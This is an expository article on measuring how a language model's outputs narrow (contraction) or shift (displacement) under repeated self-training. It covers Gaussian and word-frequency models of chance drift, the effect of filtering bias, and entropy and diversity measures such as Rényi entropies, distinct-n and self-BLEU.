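# Measuring whether a self-trained model's outputs are narrowing or moving

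## Two ways the outputs of a self-trained model can change

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It writes by drawing tokens one at a time from these probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text, so a language model defines a probability distribution over texts. Self-training means training the model on texts that it, or an earlier version of it, has written. Developers do this deliberately when they want more training data than people have produced. It also happens unintentionally when text written by one model ends up on web pages used to train the next one.

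Repeated self-training can change a model's output distribution in two ways. Contraction is a loss of spread or support, meaning the outputs cover less of what the original model's outputs covered. Displacement is a change in where the outputs lie, whether or not their spread changes. Each can occur without the other, and a measure that tracks one may not detect the other.

### The self-training loop

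The loop starts from a base model, called generation 0. A researcher gives it a set of prompts and samples a continuation for each. The researcher may then filter the continuations, for instance by keeping only those that another program scores highly. A training algorithm then adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, to make the retained texts more likely. The result is the generation-1 model, which generates the texts used to train generation 2, and so on. A chain is one complete run of this loop from a given starting point and random seed.

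Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, ran the loop in this form for ten generations, with 50,000 continuations of 50-token prompts in each. In one condition they kept all the text, in another a random 70%, and in a third the 70% that scored best on tests of question answering, coherence and summarisation. They included the random condition to separate the effect of having less text from the effect of selecting it by score. They ran every condition with five seeds.

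An unfiltered loop would change nothing if training were perfect and samples unlimited. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) notes that a successor trained only to reproduce its predecessor's distribution would do so with exact optimisation. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes three sources of error that prevent this in real loops. First, samples are finite, so rare outputs can drop out. For example, a kind of text that makes up one output in 10,000 has about a 61% chance of being absent from a sample of 5,000. Second, the model may be unable to represent the distribution exactly, however much data it gets. Third, the training procedure has its own biases. Adding a filter also changes the outputs, but this change is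 intended.

Experiments differ in what happens to old data. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, distinguish three schemes. Under replacement, each generation trains only on the newest synthetic texts. Under accumulation, the new texts join the original data and all earlier synthetic texts. The third scheme also accumulates, but each generation trains on a fixed-size sample from the pool. Shumailov and colleagues cover such schemes with a single mixture. In simplified notation, the data of generation $t+1$ follow

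$$d_{t+1} = a\,m_{t+1} + b\,d_t + c\,d_0,$$

where $m_{t+1}$ is the distribution of the newly trained model, $d_t$ the distribution of the data that trained it and $d_0$ the original distribution. The weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ sum to one and may differ between generations. Replacement sets $a = 1$.

How a measurement should be read depends on whether generated text accumulates alongside the original data or replaces it. If text accumulates and every generation adds as much as the original dataset held, the original data make up half the pool after one generation and one eleventh after ten, but they keep pulling later models back toward the start. A small change per generation under accumulation may therefore reflect this pull, and is little evidence of how far the model would change without it. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) object that replacement is unrealistic, since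 nobody deletes the internet after training a model. That is a fair objection to using replacement experiments as forecasts, but a weaker one to using them as tests of a measure, because replacement makes the changes large enough to see.

Experiments also differ in whether each generation starts from the previous generation's weights or from the base weights. *Diving into Self-Evolving Training for Multimodal Reasoning* (2024) gives examples of both, and adds a variant that also carries over the training algorithm's internal state. Guo and colleagues restart from the base weights so that only text passes from one generation to the next, which isolates the effect of the data from the gradual drift of the weights. Restarting can also give better models. In *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025), a model that continued from a fine-tuned checkpoint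 reached on average 96% of the performance of one that started from the base weights.

Displacement can depend on whether the weights carry over from one generation to the next or each generation restarts. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) seeded models with traits such as superstitious optimism and trained them to prefer their own answers. The traits grew over successive generations when the weights carried over, but mostly did not when each generation restarted.

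### Narrowing, moving, both or neither

Suppose a researcher asks a base model for 100 story openings. Forty describe the weather, 30 begin with dialogue, 20 show a character waking up and 10 quote a letter. After some generations of self-training, the researcher gives the model the same prompt again. The table gives five possible results.

| Outcome | 100 openings from the later model |
|---|---|
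| Neither | 40 weather, 30 dialogue, 20 waking, 10 letter |
| Narrowing only | 85 weather, 15 dialogue |
| Moving only | 40 spaceship, 30 courtroom, 20 battlefield, 10 laboratory |
| Narrowing and moving | 85 spaceship, 15 courtroom |
| Widening | 25 weather, 25 dialogue, 20 waking, 15 letter, 15 dream |

The model that only narrowed writes nothing the base model did not write. The model that only moved uses as many kinds of opening as the base model, in the same proportions, but none of the same kinds.

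Narrowing and movement are rarely this separate in real cases. Even in the narrowing-only row, the average opening has shifted toward the weather, because the model lost some kinds of opening more than others. Any measure based on averages will show some movement when that happens.

Narrowing and widening can also occur together in different parts of one distribution. Shumailov and colleagues found that later generations produced more of the sequences that were likely under the original model, but also a longer tail of sequences it would never have produced. Widening has also been observed on its own. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) cites an experiment with the small model GPT-2 in which the variety of short word sequences rose under unrestricted sampling and fell under five other sampling methods. Displacement can occur without repetition. In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift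 More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) retrained eight models on a shared pool of their own text, and all eight drifted toward a style with fewer function words while none began repeating itself.

Displacement can be directed or undirected. It is directed when the steps keep going the same way, both from one generation to the next and across independent chains, and undirected when it accumulates from random steps with no preferred direction. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) describes recursive training as a random walk in which the model's current parameters are the position, the random error from each finite sample supplies the step, and bias in the estimation procedure can make the walk drift in one direction.

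Suppose three chains start from the same story-writing model and differ only in their seeds. If one ends up writing about spaceships, one about courtrooms and one about battlefields, chance probably determined the topics. If all three end up writing about spaceships, something in the model, the training procedure or the filter favours that topic. A single chain that ends with spaceships isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

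Filtering a model's samples can move its outputs in a particular direction and narrow them at the same time. In Qiao and colleagues' mathematical analysis, selecting the samples nearest to a target pulls the distribution's mean toward that target and shrinks its covariance in the same step. They call these effects "mean drift" and "covariance contraction".

Neither contraction nor displacement is harmful by definition. A developer who trains a model to answer in one format wants its outputs to narrow. Zenil and colleagues say that displacement from the predecessor may be useful, neutral or destructive, and that deciding which requires a separate criterion.

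### What a measurement needs

Comparing generations requires holding several things fixed, including the prompts. If a model is asked for recipes in generation 3 and poems in generation 4, its outputs will seem to have moved even if the model has not changed.

The measurement sampler, meaning the decoding settings used to draw outputs for measurement, must also stay the same. One such setting is temperature, which rescales the model's scores before they become probabilities. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the likeliest tokens, so lowering it between generations would look like contraction even if the weights had not changed. The handling of random seeds matters too. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) took a model that repeated itself heavily when every request shared one seed, and recovered most of its diversity by giving each request its own seed, without changing the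 weights. An experimenter may deliberately vary the settings that produce the training data, provided that the measurement sampler stays fixed.

A third choice is the unit of analysis. A researcher can count words or short word sequences, compare whole texts, or compare numerical representations of their meaning. This choice can reverse the conclusion. For example, a hundred openings about a storm at sea, each in different words, are diverse in wording but nearly identical in subject.

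Measuring change requires a reference, which here is generation 0. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, divided the quality and diversity scores of their last generation by those of generation 0, a model they had fine-tuned once on human posts. This removes the effect of the first fine-tuning and leaves the effect of repeating it. They also scored 250 texts each time, however many the model had produced. The fixed number matters because a larger sample contains more distinct words, which affects many diversity scores.

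The measures themselves rest on a handful of concepts. An encoder is a frozen model that turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers called the text's embedding, and texts that the encoder treats as similar get nearby vectors. In the notation of *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), which studies models that write programs, an output of generation $t$ has the embedding $z$, and the outputs together have the mean and covariance

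$$\mu_t = \mathbb{E}[z], \qquad \Sigma_t = \mathbb{E}\big[(z-\mu_t)(z-\mu_t)^\top\big].$$

The mean $\mu_t$ is the centroid, or middle, of the cloud of outputs. Spread is how far the outputs lie from the centroid or from each other. A common summary of spread is the total variance, the sum of the diagonal entries of $\Sigma_t$. In the simplest case, contraction reduces the total variance and displacement moves the centroid.

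Entropy measures how unpredictable a draw from a distribution is. If outputs of kind $i$ have probability $q_i$, the entropy is $H(q) = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i$, in bits if the logarithm has base 2. The entropy of the story openings is 1.85 bits for the base model and 0.61 bits for the narrowed model. It is also 1.85 bits for the model that only moved, because entropy depends on the proportions, not on which kind of opening has which proportion.

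KL divergence does compare the contents. It is the average extra surprise from describing samples of one distribution $p$ with another distribution $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The divergence depends on the order of the two models. It is 0.77 bits when the samples come from the narrowed story model and the base model is the description. It is infinite when the roles are swapped, because the narrowed model gives no probability to letters or waking scenes. For the model that only moved, the divergence is infinite in both orders.

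### Why "model collapse" hides the difference

Most research on self-training goes under the name "model collapse". Shumailov and colleagues define early collapse as the loss of information about the tails of the distribution, which is a form of contraction. They define late collapse as convergence to a distribution with little resemblance to the original, "often with substantially reduced variance". Since the variance is only "often" reduced, late collapse requires the outputs to end up far from the original but doesn't require them to narrow.

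Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. Three concern the model's expected loss on real data, which must increase catastrophically, increase by any amount, or grow without bound, depending on the definition. Another three concern lost diversity: variance shrinks toward zero, distinct clusters in the data blur or disappear, or rare cases disappear. The seventh is the appearance of outputs that the real data do not support, which could come from displacement or from widening. The eighth is a change in the scaling law, the relation between the amount of training data and performance, and does not describe the outputs directly.

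The definitions based on loss cannot separate the two changes, because loss rises both when a narrowed model assigns too little probability to rare real texts and when a displaced model assigns too little to common ones. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) is similarly ambiguous. Its motivating example is a model whose diversity vanishes, but its formal definition requires only that the fitted parameters end up at least some distance from the true ones. If the parameters include both a mean and a variance, this definition covers a drifting mean as well as a vanishing variance.

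Other papers define collapse differently. Qiao and colleagues define it as shrinking variance, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, define it as error that keeps worsening, and *Context Collapse* (2026) uses both unbounded loss and shrinking variance. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, define it as degraded performance and then describe it as a gradual loss of "diversity, fidelity, or accuracy". Kovač and colleagues come closest to separating the two kinds of change. They call any mismatch with the true distribution a distribution shift and keep "collapse" for the harmful ones. But this only distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones, so a loss of diversity and a loss of quality still share a name.

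Schaeffer and colleagues give an example from linear regression in which the definition of collapse determines whether a model has collapsed. Each generation fits coefficients to data, uses them to produce new labels, and adds fresh random noise of a fixed size. If the old labels stay in the training set, the error rises and then levels off at about 1.64 times its initial value. This counts as collapse if any increase in error qualifies, but not if the error must grow without bound. If the new labels replace the old ones, the error does grow without bound but the variance does not vanish, so the model has collapsed under a definition based on error but not under one based on lost variance.

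## What chance alone does to the mean and the spread

A self-trained model's outputs would narrow and move even if nothing in its training favoured one kind of output over another, because each generation learns from a finite sample of the previous generation's outputs. To interpret a measured change, a researcher needs to know how much of it chance alone would produce. The simplest case that shows both effects is a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, repeatedly refitted to samples drawn from it.

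### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

Suppose the outputs of generation $t$ are single numbers that follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. A program draws $n$ of them, $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and fits the next Gaussian by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the sample most probable. For a Gaussian, those are the sample's own mean and the average squared distance from that mean:

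$$\mu_{t+1} = \frac1n\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma_{t+1}^2 = \frac1n\sum_i (x_i-\mu_{t+1})^2.$$

The average of $n$ independent draws differs from the true mean by a random amount with variance $\sigma_t^2/n$. The mean therefore shifts randomly each generation, up as often as down.

The variance shrinks on average because the program measures distances from the sample's mean, not the true one. The sample's mean sits in the middle of the sample wherever the sample happens to fall, so distances from it come out slightly too small. The average shortfall is exactly $\sigma_t^2/n$. Each generation therefore keeps a fraction $1-1/n$ of the expected variance, and after $t$ generations

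$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1-\tfrac1n\right)^t\sigma_0^2.$$

The steps of the mean are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up:

$$\mathbb{E}[(\mu_t-\mu_0)^2] = \frac1n\sum_{s=0}^{t-1}\mathbb{E}[\sigma_s^2] = \sigma_0^2\left[1-\left(1-\tfrac1n\right)^t\right].$$

Adding the two results gives

$$\mathbb{E}[(\mu_t-\mu_0)^2] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \sigma_0^2.$$

On average, the squared displacement of the outputs' mean grows by as much as their variance shrinks. This is because, in any sample, the average squared distance from the starting point $\mu_0$ equals the sample's variance plus the squared displacement of its mean, and fair sampling does not change the expected value of that sum.

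The table gives values for $n = 100$, in units of the starting variance and the starting standard deviation (the square root of the variance). Typical displacement is the square root of the expected squared displacement.

| Generation | Expected variance | Typical displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

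After ten generations, the outputs have lost about 10% of their variance and their mean has moved by nearly a third of a standard deviation. The variance lost and the squared displacement of the mean are both 0.096 of the starting variance. The displacement looks larger because it is the square root of that fraction, so movement tends to be more noticeable than narrowing in the early generations of a chain, even when chance is the only cause.

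The mean eventually settles because its steps are proportional to the current standard deviation, so they shrink as the outputs narrow. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, simulated 25 chains with 100 samples per generation. The standard deviation went to zero in all of them, and each mean settled at a different value. Under maximum likelihood, the final mean is typically one starting standard deviation away from the starting mean, the same distance as a single draw from the base model.

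### How the average can stay constant while chains narrow

Statisticians often divide by $n-1$ instead of $n$ when they estimate a variance, which exactly cancels the average shortfall. With this unbiased estimate, the expected variance stays at $\sigma_0^2$ in every generation, but Suresh and colleagues prove that the spread of each chain still goes to zero with probability one.

This is possible because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor. Suppose the factor were 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. Its average is 1, so the expected variance never changes. But a chain that gets one of each ends up with $1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$ of its starting variance, and a chain that gets five of each ends up with 0.24. A few chains get many high factors and become very wide, which keeps the average up. The real factors are much closer to 1 but have the same effect.

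At $n = 100$ the effect is already visible after ten generations. If we treat the logarithm of the variance as normally distributed, which is a good approximation here, the median chain under the unbiased estimate has about 0.90 of its starting variance, although the average is still 1. Under maximum likelihood the average is 0.90 and the median about 0.82. About two thirds of the maximum likelihood chains lie between 0.52 and 1.28, and roughly a third are wider than when they started, so one chain that has widened after ten generations is weak evidence against contraction.

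*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* shows by simulation that the average variance across chains can be far from the variance of a typical chain. The simulation uses a Gaussian with a known mean, so only the variance is estimated, and the estimate is unbiased. With 100 samples per generation and 10,000 chains, about 10% of the chains had at most a twentieth of their starting variance after 100 generations, and over 70% did after 500. Yet the widest chain at generation 500 had more than 10,000 times the starting variance. With $n$ samples per generation, the expected squared error of the variance after $t$ generations grows as $(1+2/n)^t - 1$, without limit, while the probability that a chain has almost no variance left approaches one.

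The claim that recursive training does not systematically shrink the variance can therefore be true of the average over chains even when the variance shrinks in nearly every chain. In other cases the claim is true by construction. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* also analyses a Gaussian whose variance is fixed at 1, so only the mean changes between generations, and the linear regression of Schaeffer and colleagues adds fresh noise of a fixed size in each generation. Neither model can narrow, so neither is evidence about whether a model that has to learn its own spread would narrow.

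The choice of estimate also affects the balance between variance and displacement. With the unbiased estimate, the expected squared displacement is $t\sigma_0^2/n$ and the expected variance does not fall to offset it, so their sum grows. In short chains the choice makes little difference to the displacement, which is 0.32 standard deviations after ten generations instead of 0.31. Over long chains the expected squared displacement grows without bound, but this growth again comes from the rare chains that become very wide, since the mean of each chain still settles.

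How long does the narrowing take? For a standard deviation $\sigma_t$ and any threshold $\epsilon$, Suresh and colleagues prove that

$$\Pr(\sigma_t > \epsilon) \le \frac{\sigma_0}{\epsilon}\,e^{-t/(4n-1)},$$

whichever of the two estimates the program uses. At $n=100$, about 2,100 generations are enough to be 95% sure that the standard deviation has fallen below a tenth of its starting value. Since this is an upper bound, the real time may be shorter. The time grows in proportion to $n$, so with large samples chance narrows a model very slowly.

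Suresh and colleagues also analyze a mixture of two equal bell curves centred at $-\mu$ and $+\mu$, each with variance $\sigma^2$. Under maximum likelihood, the expected total variance of the mixture, $\mu^2+\sigma^2$, stays constant. When the two clusters tighten, they also move apart on average, so the change does not show up in the total variance. A model could lose most of the variety within each of two topics while a measure of overall spread stayed level.

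### The same process with words

Chance affects word frequencies in much the same way. Let $p_i$ be the frequency of word $i$ in one generation. A program draws $n$ words at these frequencies, and the proportions in the sample become the next generation's frequencies. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that standard training produces exactly this rule in a simple next-word model that treats every preceding context separately.

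The expected frequency of each word never changes. A word with a frequency of 10% has an expected frequency of 10% in every later generation. But a word that happens to be missing from one sample gets a frequency of zero and cannot return.

To measure the overall narrowing, Seddik and colleagues use the probability that two words drawn from the same generation are identical, which is $\sum_i p_i^2$. Call its expected value $S_t$. Picking two words at the new frequencies amounts to picking two entries from the sample, with replacement. With probability $1/n$ both picks land on the same entry, so the words must match. Otherwise they are two independent draws from the previous generation, and match with that generation's probability. So

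$$S_{t+1} = \frac1n + \left(1-\frac1n\right)S_t, \qquad S_t = 1-\left(1-\frac1n\right)^t(1-S_0).$$

The probability that two words differ therefore falls by the same factor, $1-1/n$, as the expected variance of the Gaussian. As with the Gaussian, the expected squared displacement grows by as much as the expected spread shrinks. Because expected frequencies stay constant, the expected squared distance between the frequencies at generation $t$ and those at the start is $S_t - S_0$, which is the increase in the probability of a match.

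The rule works for any set of categories, including the four kinds of story opening described earlier (40% weather, 30% dialogue, 20% waking, 10% letter). The probability that two openings from the base model are the same kind is 0.30. With 100 samples per generation, chance raises this to 0.37 after ten generations and 0.74 after 100. Eventually only one kind remains. Seddik and colleagues prove that a word's probability of being the last one left equals its starting frequency, so 40% of chains would end with only weather and 10% with only letters. As with the Gaussian, a chain ends up repeating something like one draw from the base model.

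Their bounds on the expected time to reach this state are wide, from 93 to 6,931 generations for the story openings. In their simulations, averaged over 100 runs for each sample size, the time grew roughly in proportion to $n$. They conclude that the upper bound, which grows with $n^2$, overstates how long diversity lasts.

Rare words disappear much sooner. Suresh and colleagues show that a word's survival depends mainly on how many times it occurred in the original corpus. If it occurred $\lambda$ times, the probability that it survives $t$ generations is at least $1-e^{-\lambda g_t}$, where $g_t$ lies between $1/t$ and $3/t$. This bound is nearly exact for rare words. At ten generations, $g_t$ is about 0.17, so a word that occurred once has about a 16% chance of surviving, one that occurred ten times has about an 82% chance, and one that occurred 50 times is almost certain to survive. Suresh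 and colleagues also ran chains of simple word-sequence models on a Wikipedia corpus, generating a million tokens each time, and the share of the vocabulary that survived stayed close to their bounds.

Two measures of contraction can give very different results for the same chain. With a million samples per generation, the probability that two randomly drawn words differ falls by about 0.001% over ten generations, while about 84% of the words that occurred only once in the original corpus disappear.

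### Adding a small steady push

Now suppose that something favours one direction, for example a filter that prefers slightly longer answers. Each generation the mean moves by $b$ starting standard deviations in that direction, on top of its random step. After $t$ generations the push has contributed $bt$. The random steps have contributed about $\sqrt{t/n}$, as long as $t$ is small compared with $n$. Setting these equal gives the point at which the push overtakes chance:

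$$t \approx \frac{1}{n b^2}.$$

For $n = 100$ and $b = 0.05$, the push and chance have moved the mean by about the same amount after four generations. By the tenth, the push has moved it by 0.50 standard deviations and chance by about 0.31.

For $b = 0.01$ the formula gives 100 generations. The exact figure is about 72, because the narrowing has by then made the random steps smaller. By generation ten such a push has contributed only 0.10. Because the push and the random displacement combine as squares, this raises the typical displacement only from 0.309 to 0.325, a difference too small to see in one chain. The length of the displacement is therefore a poor guide to a small push over ten generations, and a researcher has to use its direction, by comparing successive steps or independent chains.

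Larger training samples make a push easier to see because they shrink the random steps without changing the push. With 10,000 samples per generation, a push of 0.01 matches chance after one generation. More dimensions make a push harder to see because chance moves every coordinate of an embedding, while a push may act along only one line. With $d$ coordinates of equal variance, the push takes roughly $d$ times as many generations to match chance, provided that the narrowing is still small by then.

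An experiment in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* compares an unbiased and a biased way of estimating a Gaussian's mean when the variance is fixed at 1. The unbiased method averages 100 samples. The biased method averages 200 samples and then adds $1/\sqrt{200}$, about 0.07, to every coordinate. Both have the same expected squared error in any one generation, so measuring how far a model moves in one generation would give the same result for both. Over 100 generations, however, the random errors of the unbiased method add up to a typical displacement of 1 per coordinate, while the shifts added by the biased method total about 7.

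According to the same paper, increasing the sample size each generation can keep the model near its starting point. If the estimate is unbiased, the sample size only has to grow slightly faster than the generation number $t$, as $t^{1+s}$ for any $s>0$. In simulations that began with 100 samples and ran for 2,000 generations, the error leveled off when the sample size grew as $t^{1.1}$ but kept rising when it stayed constant. Growth at that rate requires over 400,000 samples in the last generation.

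Bias makes the requirement stricter. Random steps partly cancel, so only their squares add up, but biased steps in the same direction add up in full. If the bias shrinks with sample size as $n^{-\rho}$, with $\rho$ below 1, the sample size has to grow faster than $t^{1/\rho}$. The example with $1/\sqrt{200}$ has $\rho = 1/2$, so it needs growth faster than $t^2$. If the bias does not depend on sample size, no growth in sample size is fast enough. A filter with a fixed preference would introduce this kind of bias, because generating more text for it to choose from reduces the noise but doesn't weaken the preference.

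### Entropy decay and random-walk drift

*On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (Zenil, 2026), an earlier version of the paper by Zenil and colleagues on lossy compression, divides the effects of self-training into two failure modes. The first is "entropy decay", in which finite samples reduce diversity. The second is "variance amplification", in which the mean drifts away by a random walk. In the second, the variance of the model's mean grows across independent chains, but the outputs of any one model need not become more varied.

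Zenil's model mixes a share $\alpha_t$ of outside data into each training set. With $\mu_P$ as the mean of the outside data and $\xi_t$ as the random error, the mean follows

$$\mu_{t+1} = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mu_t + \alpha_t\,\mu_P + \xi_t.$$

Outside data pull the mean back toward $\mu_P$ in every generation. If they make up a constant 10% of the training set and the random error has a standard deviation of 0.1, as it does at the start for $n = 100$, the mean's typical distance from $\mu_P$ levels off at 0.23. As the share of outside data, $\alpha_t$, goes to zero, the pull disappears, and Zenil concludes that the variance of the mean grows linearly with the number of generations.

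The mean's expected squared displacement grows linearly only if the random errors stay the same size. In the refitted Gaussian, the errors shrink along with the spread, so entropy decay eventually stops the random walk. Treating the two as separate failure modes misses this connection, which is also why the expected squared displacement under maximum likelihood can never exceed the starting variance. Zenil's division still works as a description of what to measure, especially for entropy. A Gaussian's entropy depends on the logarithm of its variance, so it falls on average even under the unbiased estimate, where the expected variance does not fall.

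### Where neural models depart from the reference case

In all these recursions, each generation trains on fair draws from the previous model, but language models' outputs often aren't fair draws. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, point out that common decoding methods favour likely sequences, so even a perfect model would produce too much of the most common kinds of text. They also found that a fine-tuned one-billion-parameter Llama model assigned clearly higher probabilities to tokens in its own output than to tokens in unseen text. The model showed no such gap before fine-tuning.

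Decoding can narrow outputs far more than chance does. If it multiplied the variance by 0.9 each generation, 35% would remain after ten generations, whereas chance alone would leave 99.9% with 10,000 samples per generation. Decoding that trims both sides of a bell curve equally also removes variance without moving the mean, so the lost variance would no longer match the mean's squared displacement. If many chains have lost much more variance than their squared displacement accounts for, decoding or training is a more likely cause than finite samples.

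The second assumption is that training recovers the sample's statistics exactly. A neural network may be unable to represent them, or training may stop before the network reaches them, and either error can shift every chain in the same direction. The training objective can also make the spread grow instead of shrink. In a Gaussian simulation by Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues, ignoring values to which the model already assigned high probability delayed the loss of variance, and ignoring too many of them could make the variance grow without limit.

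Neural models also share weights across contexts, whereas the word model of Seddik and colleagues keeps a separate table for each context. A neural model that has not seen a word in one context may still produce it there because it learned the word elsewhere. Its final layer also gives every token a nonzero probability, so a word that drops out of one training set can come back.

Shared weights also make it hard to say what $n$ is. Guo and colleagues generated 50,000 continuations per generation. If each counts as one independent draw, chance would remove 0.02% of the variance and move the mean by 0.014 standard deviations over ten generations, so almost any change a reader would notice must have another cause. But Seddik and colleagues point out that when a corpus has many contexts, each gets few samples and can lose its variety quickly. The right $n$ may be in the tens of thousands for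 a whole corpus but only ten for one prompt.

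## Entropy and word counts as measures of contraction

The number of distinct words in a model's output and the probability that two randomly drawn words differ both measure contraction. Chance alone can remove most of the rarest words, which lowers the count but hardly changes the probability. Each measure corresponds to a Rényi entropy, and Rényi entropies differ in how much weight they give to common words. When a model trains on its own text, some of these entropies can rise while others fall.

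### Four entropies of one text

Let $p_i$ be the share of a text's words that are word $i$, and call the text's distinct words its types. For any order $\alpha \ge 0$ other than 1, the Rényi entropy in bits is

$$H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\log_2 \sum_i p_i^{\alpha},$$

where the sum runs over the types that occur. At order 0 every term equals 1, so $H_0$ is the logarithm of the number of types, or richness. As the order approaches 1, the formula approaches the entropy used earlier for the story openings, $-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$, whose full name is Shannon entropy. Order 2 gives the collision entropy, $-\log_2\sum_i p_i^2$, in which the sum is the probability that two randomly drawn words match. As the order grows without limit, only the commonest word matters, and the formula approaches the min-entropy, $-\log_2\max_i p_i$. Raising probabilities to a high power shrinks the small ones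 much more than the large ones, which is why high orders depend mostly on common words.

Suppose a model writes 100 words. The word "the" occurs 40 times, four other words occur 10 times each, and 20 words occur once each. After some generations of self-training, the model writes another 100 words. Now "the" occurs 20 times, the same four words occur 15 times each, four of the 20 rare words occur 5 times each, and the other 16 do not occur. The table gives the four entropies in bits. The numbers in brackets are $2^{H_\alpha}$, the number of equally common words that would have the same entropy.

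| Entropy | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richness, $H_0$ | 4.64 (25) | 3.17 (9) | −1.47 |
| Shannon, $H_1$ | 3.19 (9.1) | 2.97 (7.8) | −0.22 |
| Collision, $H_2$ | 2.31 (5.0) | 2.84 (7.1) | +0.53 |
| Min-entropy, $H_\infty$ | 1.32 (2.5) | 2.32 (5.0) | +1.00 |

Richness falls because most of the distinct words disappeared, and min-entropy rises because the share of the text taken up by "the" halved. All four values are correct, so whether this vocabulary narrowed depends on the order of the entropy measure, which sets how much weight common words get.

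Some researchers divide the Shannon entropy by the logarithm of the number of types, so that they can compare texts of different lengths. The normalised score measures how evenly a text uses the words it contains, so it can rise even when the vocabulary shrinks. In the example it rises from 0.69 to 0.94, although the Shannon entropy and the number of types both fell. Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Model Collapse in Large Language Models*, used this score on Llama-2-7B, which they trained for ten generations on its own continuations of 1,000 documents. The score fell for Wikipedia articles, BBC news and scientific abstracts. Gambetta and colleagues also built networks linking nouns and verbs that occurred in the same sentence, and these networks lost nodes over the generations. Together the two results suggest that the model used fewer distinct words and used them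 less evenly, which normalised entropy alone could not have shown.

### Type-token ratio, distinct-n and self-BLEU

The type-token ratio is the number of types divided by the number of words. Distinct-$n$ extends it to phrases by dividing the number of different $n$-word sequences by the total number of $n$-word sequences, so distinct-1 is the type-token ratio. For texts of equal length, distinct-1 carries the same information as $H_0$. In the example, distinct-1 falls from 0.25 to 0.09 and $H_0$ falls by 1.47 bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of 25/9.

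Scores of this kind respond early to the loss of rare items. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) repeatedly refits a model of short word sequences to its own text and finds that rare words and phrases disappear first. But distinct-$n$ counts a phrase once however often it recurs, so it responds weakly when one phrase takes over. Liu and Han recovered most of a repetitive model's diversity by giving each request its own seed. Distinct-4 then reached 0.82, only moderately below the base model's 0.999, even though a single phrase opened 46% of the samples.

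Self-BLEU measures overlap between outputs. BLEU, a score from machine translation, is based on the share of a text's short word sequences that also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the model's other outputs as the references, so a high value means the outputs repeat one another's wording. It is more sensitive to common phrases than distinct-$n$ is, because those phrases are the most likely to appear in another output.

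A running total of distinct words is a poor measure of contraction because it can never fall. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) studies language models that interact for hundreds of rounds without retraining. By round 500, the average run had used 3,572 distinct words, more than the 3,382 expected from random draws at the run's own word frequencies. The vocabulary kept growing even though, according to the paper's title, the systems were collapsing semantically.

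### Next-token entropy and whole-text entropy

A language model has a separate distribution over the next token for every context. The entropy of each distribution reflects how many continuations are likely in that context. The entropy of the model's output as a whole also depends on how much these distributions differ between contexts.

For collision probability, an exact identity links the two levels. Let $p_c(v)$ be the probability of token $v$ in context $c$, and let $\bar p(v)$ be its average over contexts. The variance of $p_c(v)$ across contexts is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Adding this up over all tokens and rearranging gives

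$$\sum_v \bar p(v)^2 \;=\; \overline{C} - V,$$

where $\overline{C}$ is the average collision probability within a context and $V$ is the total variance across contexts.

Suppose a model is certain that "York" follows "New" and that "Angeles" follows "Los". Two draws from the same context always match, so $\overline{C}=1$. Averaged over the two contexts, each token has probability 0.5, so the collision probability of the mean distribution is 0.5. The difference between these two values, 0.5, is $V$. The model's next-token entropy is zero in each context, but the tokens it produces across both contexts have one bit of entropy.

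Real models show the same gap. *Richness Is Not Evenness*, by Pranjal Srivastava, applies the identity to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 200 fixed passages from books. At temperature 1, the average within-context collision probability was 0.27, and the collision entropy of the mean distribution was 6.63 bits. At temperature 0.1, the within-context probability rose to 0.90, so the model typically put nearly all its probability on one next token. The entropy of the mean distribution fell only to 5.65 bits, because the likely token differed between passages.

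Next-token and whole-text measures of contraction can therefore give different results. Lowering the temperature or removing the least likely tokens always lowers the collision entropy within a context. But neither step determines whether the whole text narrows, because both also change $V$. Gambetta and colleagues measured next-token probabilities for the first token after 1,000 unseen prompts. Over the generations, the probabilities became more unequal, and more predictions were nearly certain. This shows narrowing within contexts, regardless of how the variety between them changed.

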